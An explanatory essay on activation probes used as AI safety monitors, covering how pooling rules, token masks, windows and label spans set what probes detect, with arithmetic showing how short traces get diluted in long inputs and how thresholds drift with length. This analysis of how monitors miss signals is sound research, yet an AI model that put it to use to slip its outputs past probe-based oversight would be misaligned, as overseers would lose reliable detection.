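# How assumptions about a concept's size and duration decide what activation probes can find

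## What a probe reads, and where it assumes a size

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers as input and predicts whether a concept is present in what the network is processing, such as a bird in a photograph or a lie in a chatbot's reply. Researchers use probes to study what networks have learned. Companies have also begun to use them as monitors, because the network computes those numbers anyway and the probe adds very little computation. Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

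A concept seldom fills the whole input. A bird may take up one corner of a picture, and a lie may be a single clause in a long answer. Anyone who builds a probe therefore has to guess, usually without saying so, how much of the input the concept will occupy and where its signs will appear. If the guess is wrong, the probe can miss a concept that the network represents well.

### Activations, layers and positions

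A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. Most layers produce a grid or row of results, and each place in it is called a position. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and position.

ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Partway through the network, the output is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, or 196 positions, with 1,024 numbers at each. A vision transformer, the other common kind of image network, first cuts the photograph into square patches. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the number of patches as hw/p², where h and w are the image's height and width and p is the side of a patch. With 16-pixel patches, that is 224 × 224 / 16², or 196 again. The network adds one more position, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches and supplies the final answer. In a language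 model, the positions are tokens, which are the words and pieces of words the model splits text into.

The linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call the most well-studied kind, works on a single activation x. It consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in x, and an offset b. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results (the dot product), so that the score is

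s = w · x + b.

For an activation (2, −1, 3), weights w = (1, 0, 0.5) and offset b = 0, the score s is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The probe flags the concept when s exceeds a threshold τ. Training finds w and b from labelled examples and does not change the network. Logistic regression, the usual method, finds the weights that best separate examples with the concept from examples without it. A cruder method sets w to the difference between the two groups' average activations.

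In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained probes at a series of layers in ResNet-50 to identify the object in a photograph. The error fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the deepest layer they measured. A 14-by-14 grid with 1,024 numbers per cell holds about 200,000 numbers, so to save memory they pooled each channel over the grid and kept 1,024. Pooling also discarded where in the picture anything was and how much room it took up. The same pooling applied to the raw pixels would leave three numbers, one per colour, so the 99% error there may reflect the pooling as much as the pixels.

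### Thresholds and error rates

For a fixed τ, a probe's false-negative rate is the share of inputs containing the concept that it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the concept that it flags. Raising τ lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer it for comparing probes because different training methods put scores on different scales, and no single threshold suits them all.

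A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to detect high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Even that false-positive rate would produce ten thousand false alarms a day on a service that handles a million ordinary conversations daily.

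### Concept extent, trace extent and label span

The concept extent is the share of the input that the concept occupies. If a bird covers 3 of the 196 patches in a photograph, its extent is 1.5%. In a 2,000-token reply that is true except for one false clause of 10 tokens, the extent of the falsehood is 0.5%.

The trace extent is the number of positions whose activations carry a readable sign of the concept. It can easily differ from the concept extent. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used a dot product like the one above to score tokens inside and outside labelled concepts. On one image collection, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens outside it. But most images containing the concept had at least one such high-scoring token. So the bird might show clearly in one of its three patches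 and hardly at all in the other two.

The trace can also lie outside the part of the input that expresses the concept. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reported that some image patches have unusually large activations, and that a classifier given just one of them identified what the image showed much more accurately than one given an ordinary patch. These patches often fall on featureless background, so a patch of empty sky may help a probe detect the bird elsewhere in the image. In text, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found evidence that models collect the sentiment of a phrase at later commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tracked signs of an answer's correctness across whole replies. The signal was strong right after the question, faded, peaked at the exact words of the answer,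 and rose again more weakly near the end.

Label span is a property of the training data, the stretch of input that one label describes. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of probing methods for vision, lists labels for a whole image, masks that outline the concept, and marks at its centre. For the bird, these would span 196, 3 and 1 patches respectively. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a transcript as containing a falsehood when its last reply includes at least one statement that the model, by their criteria, believes to be false. Ten false tokens are therefore enough to give all 2,000 tokens that label.

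| | Bird in a photograph | False clause in a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concept extent | 3 of 196 patches | 10 of 2,000 tokens |
| Trace extent | Unknown until someone measures it; perhaps one bird patch and a patch of sky | Unknown until someone measures it; perhaps the last word of the clause and the next full stop |
| Label span | 196 patches for an image label, 3 for a mask | 2,000 tokens for a reply label, 10 for a marked clause |

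### Why a position covers more than one pixel or word

The activation at one position depends on more of the input than that position alone. In a convolutional network, each cell is computed from a small block of cells in the layer below, which are computed from blocks of their own. Two layers of 3-by-3 filters therefore cover 5 by 5 pixels, and further layers widen the region. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines this region, the receptive field, as the part of the input that produces a given activation. A network with a small receptive field may be unable to recognise a large object.

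At each layer of a transformer, attention adds to the activation at one position a weighted blend of activations from other positions, with weights computed afresh for every input. In a vision transformer, the blend can include every patch and the class token. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) traced one route by which background patches pick up information about the whole image. In DINOv2, the affected patches first drew heavily on the class token, which received up to 40% of their attention at layer 15. Their activations did not grow abnormally large until a few layers later. Blocking this route reduced the size of those activations by 76%, which is good evidence that the route helps cause the abnormality.

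In most language models, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Token 2,000 can carry information from all 1,999 tokens before it, but none from those after it. A trace of the false clause can therefore appear only at the clause or later. The early signal in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* must reflect something else, which the paper suggests is the model's general ability to answer the question.

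Bajwa and Poesio's training data for deception depend on this flow of information. Each example opens with an instruction that the assistant is honest or deceptive, followed by the start of a true sentence from the assistant, such as one about Pluto. In the Pluto example, the probe is allowed to read only the 7 tokens of the unfinished sentence, out of 56, and these are identical in the honest and deceptive versions. Without attention, their activations would also be identical, and no probe could tell the two versions apart. Any difference the probe learns comes from the earlier instruction.

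A position can carry information from distant tokens without carrying it in a form that a probe can read. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to the common practice of reading only the last token of a statement. For "Boston is in the US.", this practice assumes that any sign of truth that arose at "US" is still intact at the full stop.

### Four choices that assume an extent

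Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish a probe's capacity, the number of its parameters, from its input span, the set of activations it receives. Adding parameters doesn't help a probe detect a trace that lies outside its input span. Four design choices determine which activations a probe uses and how much weight each one gets, and all four involve an assumption about size.

The first is the read window, the block of neighbouring positions that the probe scores together. Choosing a window assumes that it holds enough of the trace to recognise. According to Schwalbe's review, the method Net2Vec scores one cell of the grid at a time, some of its successors score a window of several cells, and TCAV scores the entire grid at once. Because TCAV has separate weights for every cell, it needs training images that show the concept in the places and sizes the concept will have later.

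The token mask determines which tokens of a transcript the probe may read, and it assumes that the concept's trace falls on those tokens. Bajwa and Poesio include only the assistant's words when probing for deception. For high-stakes conversations they include every speaker's words, because they reason that anyone can turn a conversation serious. They also exclude the fixed formatting markers around each turn, which had made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and had been weakening the pooled signal.

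Pooling turns many positions into one score for the whole input, so each pooling rule assumes roughly how many positions carry the trace. An average works best when many do, while a maximum needs only one. McKenzie and colleagues tried six rules and got their best results from the plain average and two kinds of weighted average, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. They also found that a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Kramár and colleagues replaced averaging with a form of maximum to prevent this kind of dilution in long inputs.

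Finally, the label span and the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, together assume a size. If the loss applies the reply's label to every token, it assumes that the falsehood fills the reply and penalises the probe for giving low scores to 1,990 tokens of true text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a looser rule, multiple-instance learning, in which a positive label means that at least one token is positive and a negative label means that none is. They still have to set what share of the tokens in positive examples counts as positive, so an assumption about extent remains, but as a number that someone can inspect and change.

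### Three reasons a probe can miss a concept

A probe's performance depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network's activations. Yet researchers often read low performance as a sign that the property being probed for is absent from the activations or present only in an unusable form, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*.

Sometimes a probe fails because the network does not represent the concept, at least at the layer in question. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to try to separate deceptive from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion. Accuracy was also near chance in early layers and peaked in the middle ones. A chance result can have several causes, but the same approach worked on larger models and deeper layers,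 so it is reasonable to think the concept was absent where the probes failed. It may also have been present in a form that no linear probe can read.

A second possibility is that the network represents the concept but the probe learned from the wrong examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. It attributed far less to pooling, the rule for combining tokens, which is a reason not to blame pooling for every failure. But these shares depend on the inputs tested. When all the replies are short, the choice between an average and a maximum can make little difference.

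The remaining reason is extent. Extent causes a false negative when a probe fails to flag an input that a comparable probe would have flagged. The comparable probe uses the same layer, training examples and false-positive rate, and differs only in its read window, token mask, pooling or label span. The information is in the activations, but the probe's form prevents it from being detected. Alain and Bengio illustrate the general point with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would warn a person in time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a theory in which the amount of usable information depends on the observer's limits. For a probe, those limits include a window that is too narrow or an average over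 too many positions.

The simplest check for the bird is to look at the 196 patch scores before pooling. If the bird's patches score far higher than the rest but the photograph still falls below the threshold, the problem is pooling. Low scores everywhere are harder to interpret. The network may not represent the bird, the training photographs may have been unsuitable, or the label span may have been too wide, since training on 193 patches of sky and branches labeled "bird" distorts the weight vector. Retraining on the same photographs with the bird outlined would show whether the label span caused the low scores.

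## The arithmetic of pooling

Pooling combines the scores of the bird photograph's 196 patches, or the reply's 2,000 tokens, into one number. With a simple model of the noise, we can work out which traces each pooling rule will miss.

### Eight rules and the extents they assume

The scores are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where n is the number of positions the token mask keeps, and S is the pooled score. Any weights pᵢ in the table are positive and add up to 1.

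| Rule | Pooled score S | Extent it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | One position, at a known place |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | A good share of the input |
| Maximum | The largest sᵢ | One position, anywhere |
| Maximum of window means | The largest average of w consecutive scores | About w neighbouring positions |
| Top-K | The average of the K largest scores | About K positions, adjacent or not |
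| Exponential moving average | The largest Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = a·sᵢ + (1 − a)·Eᵢ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | A run of about (2 − a)/a positions |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ pᵢsᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/φ) | Few positions if φ is small, most of the input if φ is large |
| Learned attention | Σ pᵢ(v · xᵢ), with pᵢ proportional to exp(q · xᵢ) | Whatever suited the training inputs |

The top-K rule is the same as the maximum when K = 1 and the mean when K = n. The window rule also goes from the maximum to the mean as w grows from 1 to n. Choosing K or w therefore means guessing how many tokens the concept spans. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens and a φ of 5. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) describes HaMI, a detector of false statements that uses the top-K rule.

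Reading only the last token works if the network has carried the trace to the end of the text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made this more likely by appending a request to judge whether the text contained harmful biological information, then reading the activation at the end of that request. The drawback is that the model has to process the extra tokens.

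Learned attention uses one weight vector, q, to determine how much each position counts and another, v, to determine what it contributes. Each such pair is called a head, and a probe can add up the outputs of several heads. The research group EleutherAI also gave each head a learned preference for early or late positions. If q is zero and there is no such preference, the head computes a mean. If the preference for late positions is infinitely strong, it reads only the last token. A head can reproduce either rule, but training won't necessarily make it do so. On one group of datasets where last-token probes beat mean probes, EleutherAI's eight-head attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes.

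It can also matter whether a probe pools scores or activations. For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation, but this equality does not hold for the maximum. Fujikawa and Sato's own detector computes a set of learned features at every token and takes each feature's largest value across the tokens. One value may come from token 12 and another from token 400, so the detector can combine evidence that no single token contains. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared this kind of maximum with the mean and the last token on text about companies' environmental, social and governance records. The last token did best on the environmental task, and the maximum did best on the social and governance tasks.

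### The length of a moving average

An exponential moving average has no edges, so its length is less obvious than a window's. The newest score has weight a, the one before it a(1 − a), then a(1 − a)², and so on. If the scores have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. After the first few positions that comes to σ²a/(2 − a), the value Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, give for charts that monitor factory processes. A plain average of m scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

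m = (2 − a)/a.

SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a page of a statistics software manual, has the same relation the other way round, as a = 2/(m + 1).

Cunningham and colleagues used a = 0.5, which had done best in preliminary tests and gives an effective length of 3 tokens. They used this moving average only for evaluation. They trained the weights with a plain mean, which treats the concept as if it filled the prompt, so the assumed duration changed from the whole prompt in training to three tokens in evaluation. They also mapped each score to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging. After a run of scores near 0, one token with the highest possible score therefore raises the average only to about 0.5, and three in a row raise it to about 0.875.

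Matching a trace of 20 tokens would require a ≈ 0.095. Faint traces call for even longer averages. In Lucas and Saccucci's tables, a chart allowed one false alarm per 500 observations on average detects a shift of 2σ soonest with a ≈ 0.36, an effective length of 4 to 5 observations, and a shift of 0.5σ soonest with a = 0.05, an effective length of 39. But a fault in a factory persists until someone fixes it, whereas a trace in a text may last only a few words, and an average much longer than the trace consists mostly of noise.

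### A short trace against the noise of a long text

Suppose the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A trace adds d to the scores at k of the n positions. We can measure detectability by how much the trace raises S, divided by the standard deviation of S when there is no trace. If the pooled score is normally distributed, a false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the noise mean. At a ratio of 2.33, the probe then catches half of the inputs that contain the concept.

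Under the mean, the trace raises S by kd/n, and averaging shrinks the noise to σ/√n. The ratio is

(kd/n) / (σ/√n) = kd / (σ√n).

A trace of 20 tokens with d = 2σ gives a ratio of 40/31.6 = 1.26 in a text of 1,000 tokens, and the probe catches 14% of such texts. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.13 and the probe catches 1.4%, barely more than its false-positive rate. For the probe to catch half of the texts, a trace of this strength would have to cover 37 tokens in the shorter text and 368 in the longer one.

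If a concept instead fills a fixed share of the input, it is easier to detect in longer inputs. When k is always a tenth of n, for example, the ratio grows with √n.

Dilution also affects the gradient, the signal that adjusts a probe's weights during training. Suppose every feature responds to only 2% of tokens, and its strongest response comes from the token with the largest activation. By Fujikawa and Sato's bound, the gradient is then at least 50 times as large under their feature-by-feature maximum as under the mean.

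The maximum doesn't average anything away, but it has to beat the luckiest of n noise scores. That score grows roughly as

σ√(2 ln n),

or 3.7σ for 1,000 tokens and 4.8σ for 100,000. The formula runs somewhat high: half of the time, the largest noise score is below 3.2σ and 4.35σ. But a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold that noise seldom reaches, and the exact values are 4.26σ and 5.20σ. The trace also gets some luck, since the highest of its 20 tokens typically scores about 3.9σ. In the shorter text, then, the trace often holds the highest score and still falls below the threshold. The probe catches 22% of these texts, and 2.4% of the longer ones.

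Averaging over a window of w tokens reduces the noise to σ/√w. If the window fits inside the trace, its signal-to-noise ratio is d√w/σ, which rises with w. If the window is longer than the trace, the ratio is kd/(σ√w), which falls with w. The ratio therefore peaks at w = k, where it is d√k/σ, or 8.9 in this example. As with the maximum, the threshold for the window rule has to allow for the highest score that noise alone is likely to produce across many windows. That threshold is about 4.1 standard deviations at 1,000 tokens and 5.1 at 100,000, both well below the trace's 8.9.

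The window doesn't have to match the length of the trace exactly. A window half or twice as long as the trace still gives a ratio of 6.3. A 40-token window like McKenzie and colleagues' would give that ratio here, as would Kramár and colleagues' 10-token window if it weighted its tokens equally. A 200-token window would give only 2.8.

The table shows what share of the texts containing the trace each rule catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. The window figures are approximate because overlapping windows share tokens.

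| Trace | Mean | Maximum | 20-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens at 2σ, in 1,000 | 14% | 22% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 tokens at 2σ, in 100,000 | 1.4% | 2.4% | Over 99.9% |
| All 1,000 tokens at 0.2σ | Over 99.9% | 2.4% | About 20% |
| 1 token at 8σ, in 100,000 | 1.1% | 99.7% | About 1% |

The faint trace in the third row gives the mean a ratio of 6.3, but it raises a 20-token window by only 0.9 standard deviations, and no single token stands out. In the fourth row, the window averages one very strong token over 20 positions and misses it. Every rule finds almost everything in one row and misses most of the signal in another.

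On the first row, top-K with K = 20 has a ratio of only about 3, because noise supplies about 12 of the 20 highest scores. The window does much better because it also relies on the trace tokens being next to each other, and it would lose that advantage if they were scattered.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition* (Boureau, Ponce and LeCun, 2010) found a similar limit on the maximum in images. It considered features that are either on or off at each position. Suppose a feature is on at 1% of positions in one class of image and at 0.01% in the other. In a pool of 1,000 positions, the maximum is on for nearly every image in the first class and for 9.5% of those in the second. In a pool of 100,000, it is on for nearly every image in both classes, so it can't distinguish them. In this example, the mean separates the classes better as the pool grows, because the feature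 stays on at the same share of positions in each class.

Their experiments on photographs fit this pattern. With 256 features, a smoothed maximum identified 37.9% of objects in one collection when it pooled 1,024 positions, and 42.0% when they set it to a pool of 256. The mean's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.6% with smaller pools.

The model assumes that the probe's weights work equally well at every position, which may be false. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted weights at the last token and then took the maximum over all tokens. This did worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The paper notes that weights fitted to every token might have done better, so the result does not count against maximum pooling in general.

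Real noise may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and a single one can determine the maximum. A single word can also change the result of a weighted average. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

### Why attention also dilutes

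Learned attention lets the probe give the trace more weight than the rest, but the weights still have to add up to 1. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026), a study of how search systems summarise long texts, argues that attention and the mean both dilute because they blend all the positions.

The number q · xᵢ that sets a position's weight is its attention logit. If the k trace tokens have logits g higher than all the others, their combined share of the weight is

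k·exp(g) / (k·exp(g) + n − k).

The share reaches one half when g = ln((n − k)/k), which is about ln(n/k) for a short trace. A trace of 20 tokens needs a lead of 3.9 in 1,000 tokens and 10.7 in 900,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of the prompts on which Kramár and colleagues measured such failures. A lead of 10.7 means each trace token has about 45,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

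Training only on short texts doesn't push a probe to learn such a large lead. If it learned a lead of 6, the 20 tokens would hold 89% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 7.5% in one of 100,000 and 0.9% in one of 900,000. The softmax-weighted rule has the same problem, except that it uses scores divided by φ instead of logits. At φ = 5, the trace's scores would have to lead by 54 for the trace to hold half the weight in a text of 900,000 tokens.

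A trace with a small share of the weight can still be detectable. If the other tokens all have equal logits, their noise averages out almost completely. With d = 2σ, a share of 0.9% raises S by 0.018σ, against noise of only 0.001σ, so a lower threshold would detect the trace. But real logits vary, and if the background logits have a standard deviation of 2, the tokens with high logits take most of the weight. The trace's share then falls to 0.12% and its signal-to-noise ratio to 0.3, so changing the threshold does not help.

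Attention can also go to the wrong tokens in a short text. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the contribution from v at the word "jammer" signalled high stakes, but q put the most weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

Kramár and colleagues compute attention within windows of 10 tokens and take the maximum over windows, so a trace token shares attention weight with only 9 neighbours, however long the prompt is. The window containing the trace must still score higher than the noise in all the other windows.

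### When the threshold no longer fits

A probe can fail on a longer text because its threshold was chosen on shorter ones, even if the trace is as easy to separate from noise as before. When token scores are pooled by taking their mean, a threshold of 0.074σ gives 1% false positives at 1,000 tokens. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a trace of 2,000 tokens at 2σ raises the mean by 0.04σ. The noise in the mean is about 0.003σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.6. The old threshold still misses the trace practically every time, while a threshold of 0.0074σ, chosen for the new length, catches it practically every time.

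A new threshold barely helps with the 20-token trace. At 100,000 tokens, it raises the detection rate only from 0% to 1.4%, because the trace can no longer be separated from the noise under this rule, and only a different rule would help.

The maximum shifts in the opposite direction, rising as the text gets longer. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate at 1,000 tokens has a rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, at 100,000 tokens, because there are a hundred times as many places where noise can cross it. Window means shift by about the same amount. A monitor that uses the mean therefore stops flagging long inputs, while one that uses a maximum raises false alarms on most of them.

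On short inputs, the mean's false-positive rate climbs. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked this out for detectors of AI-written text, many of which average a score over tokens just as a mean-pooled probe does. If a threshold gives 1% false positives at length n₀, the rate at length n is

1 − Φ(2.33·√(n/n₀)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. At half the original length the rate is 5.0%, and at a quarter it is 12.2%.

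Their tests on real detectors support the formula, but only where its assumptions hold. They set thresholds for 5% false positives at 200 tokens, then applied them to 10-token passages, where the formula predicts 36% false positives. The Binoculars detector, whose average score on human text does not depend on length, produced 29.4%. A simpler detector based on how probable each word is produced 1.0%, because its average score on human text drops sharply in short passages. Anyone who moves a probe to a new length should therefore check both the average and the spread of its scores on harmless inputs.

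Janga and Zhan then set a separate threshold for each length. This brought the false-positive rate to 5% on average at every length they tested. Binoculars still caught only 10.5% of AI-written passages at 10 tokens, compared with 59% at 200 tokens, because short passages contain less evidence.

AUROC can hide this kind of problem because it ignores the threshold. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Its probes used the difference between the activations of two versions of a claim. Only the last token contributed to that difference when the probes averaged over tokens, so averaging divided the last-token difference by the length of the claim. Over 5,030 claims, the measured ratio of the last-token difference to the averaged difference matched the length almost exactly. Removing this division raised the AUROC of one type of probe by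 just 0.022, but it lowered the share of claims that the probe classified as true from 66% to 55%.

The number of tokens in the mean also grows as a model writes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) applied a probe to the running mean of the activations while a model generated its answer. Some error-free answers briefly crossed the probe's threshold near the start, when the mean covered few tokens, and then settled below it. Answers with a planted error crossed when the error appeared and stayed above. If only the error's own tokens had raised the probe's score, the score should have fallen again as more tokens entered the mean. Either the later tokens also carried signs of the error, or the answers ended before there were enough later tokens to bring the score back below the threshold.

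### Correlated noise

The calculations so far assume that the noise at each position is independent, which is unlikely because neighbouring tokens share context. Boureau and colleagues say the assumption is false for images, but use it because its predictions can be tested.

A common model of correlated noise sets the noise at each token to r times the noise at the previous one, plus a new independent term. When n is large, pooling n such tokens reduces noise only as much as pooling n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, the value in Janga and Zhan's simulations, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 540 independent tokens. With r = 0.9, they are equivalent to about 53.

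The mean's ratio for the faint trace drops from 6.3 with independent noise to 4.6 at r = 0.3 and 1.5 at r = 0.9. The 20-token window's ratio on its matching trace drops from 8.9 to 6.7 and then to 2.7. A window needs a ratio of about 4 to stand out from the others in a 1,000-token text, so at r = 0.9 this method would probably miss even the trace that suits it best. Correlation affects the maximum less, because correlated noise has fewer independent chances to produce a high score. This lowers the threshold slightly, although the trace's tokens also have fewer chances.

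Correlation also means that it takes a longer text to detect a faint trace. If every token carries a signal of 0.2σ, Janga and Zhan's formula requires about 250 independent tokens to catch 80% of such texts at a 1% false positive rate. At r = 0.3, it takes about 470. Correlation doesn't change their formula for threshold drift, because it widens the noise by the same factor at both lengths.

Noise that a whole text shares is more damaging to the mean. A topic or writing style might raise every score in one text and lower every score in another, and averaging within a text does not remove that offset. Lucas and Saccucci describe the same problem in chemical plants, where taking more samples at once reduces only the short-term part of the variation. If these offsets have a standard deviation of 0.1σ, the mean's ratio for the faint trace falls from 6.3 to 1.9, and its detection rate falls from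 nearly 100% to 34%. Even an endless text would not lift the ratio above 2. An offset of that size barely affects the 20-token window, because the window's threshold is already about 0.9σ.

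## Convolutional networks: the size and place a probe assumes

In a convolutional network, a cell near the input depends on a few pixels, while one near the output may depend on most of the image, so the size of concept that a one-cell probe can recognise varies with the layer. A probe that reads every cell at once avoids that limit, but it may learn to detect the concept only where it appeared in the training images.

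### How much of the picture one cell covers

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced a family of image classifiers built from very small filters. One of these, VGG16, has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. According to *Aff-Wild Database and AffWildNet* (2019), every convolution uses 3-by-3 filters with a stride of one, meaning they move one cell at a time. After each block, a pooling layer takes the maximum over 2-by-2 cells with a stride of two.

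Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, compute the width of the receptive field one layer at a time:

Rₖ = Rₖ₋₁ + (fₖ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₖ₋₁), with R₀ = 1.

Here Rₖ is the width of the receptive field in pixels at layer k, fₖ is the width of that layer's filter, and the s terms are the strides of the layers below. The product of these strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in layer k − 1.

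The first convolution in VGG16 widens the receptive field from 1 pixel to 3, and the second widens it to 5. The first pooling layer adds 1 pixel and doubles the distance between cells, so each convolution in the next block adds 4 pixels instead of 2. After the fourth pooling layer, the field is 100 pixels wide and the cells are 16 pixels apart. The last three convolutions add 32 pixels each, for widths of 132, 164 and 196.

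| Last convolution of | Grid | Distance between cells | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 pixel | 5 pixels |
| Block 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Block 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 40 pixels |
| Block 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 92 pixels |
| Block 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 196 pixels |

The last grid also has 196 cells, but this is a coincidence. The final pooling layer adds 16 pixels to the receptive field, which gives the 212 that *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists for the whole network.

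A cell in the middle of the last grid can depend on 77% of a 224-pixel photograph. The field of a corner cell reaches 106 pixels into the photograph and 90 pixels beyond its edge, into the padding, which is the border of zeros that the network adds around each grid. Corner cells therefore differ from central ones regardless of what the photograph shows.

### Why the effective field is smaller

Most of the pixels in a receptive field have little influence on the cell. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the routes from each pixel to the cell. With two layers of 3-wide filters, the central pixel in a row has three routes, its neighbours have two, and the outermost pixels have one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre has nine routes and each corner has one.

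As layers accumulate, the influence takes the shape of a normal curve. For n layers with stride 1, equal weights and filters of width k, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12).

The full field grows in proportion to n, but this central region grows only with √n. Nine layers of 3-wide filters have a field of 19 pixels and a standard deviation of 2.4. Thirty-six layers have a field of 73 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 4.9.

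The same reasoning gives a rough figure for VGG16. If all its weights were equal and its pooling layers took averages, the standard deviation at the last convolution would be about 26 pixels. About 95% of the influence along a row would then come from the central 104 of the 196 pixels.

Trained networks do not have equal weights, so Luo and colleagues also measured the effective field, using gradients to find how much each pixel affected a central output. In a residual network for labelling street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. (The terms vary: Le and Borji use "effective receptive field" for the full field.)

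The overlap between fields also makes the trace extent larger than the concept extent. In VGG16's last convolution, a single pixel at the centre of the photograph can affect 12 by 12 cells, though by the rough estimate above, most of its effect falls on about 40 of them. A small bird can therefore leave a trace in cells that lie over sky.

### From one filter to the whole map

At each cell, every filter in a layer produces one number. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested each filter separately as a concept detector. They set a threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceeded across all cells and images. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the labelled regions for each of 1,197 concepts, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. A filter counted as a detector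 for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04.

The 0.5% threshold involves an assumption about a concept's size. On a 14-by-14 grid, it allows an average of about one cell per image. If grey, one of the labelled colours, covered more than an eighth of all the pixels in the collection, even a filter that responded only to grey would mark less than 0.5/12.5, or 4%, of the grey area, so it would never count as a detector.

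Fong and Vedaldi's (2018) Net2Vec method also reads one cell at a time but learns a weight for every filter. They found that the best single filter for a concept often scored zero on images that contained the concept, in many cases because no activation passed the threshold. Combining filters worked better on average. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or with an average size below 1% of the image, which is about two cells on a 14-by-14 grid.

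The grid's resolution also mattered. GoogLeNet, another image classifier, did worse than VGG16 when probed at a 7-by-7 layer, but better when probed at an earlier 14-by-14 layer. The two layers differ in other ways too, but the result fits the researchers' explanation that the 7-by-7 grid was too coarse.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which flattens all of a layer's activations into one list and trains a linear classifier on it. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector. According to Schwalbe's review, some later methods averaged over the grid first to save memory. The review also describes a compromise by Schwalbe and Schels (2020), who gave the probe a block of cells, called a kernel, large enough to provide context for the concept.

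| Method | What one score reads in VGG16's last convolution | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 filter at 1 cell | None, only a threshold |
| Net2Vec | 512 filters at 1 cell | 512 |
| Sized kernel | 512 filters in a block of h by w cells | 512 × h × w |
| TCAV | 512 filters at all 196 cells | 100,352 |

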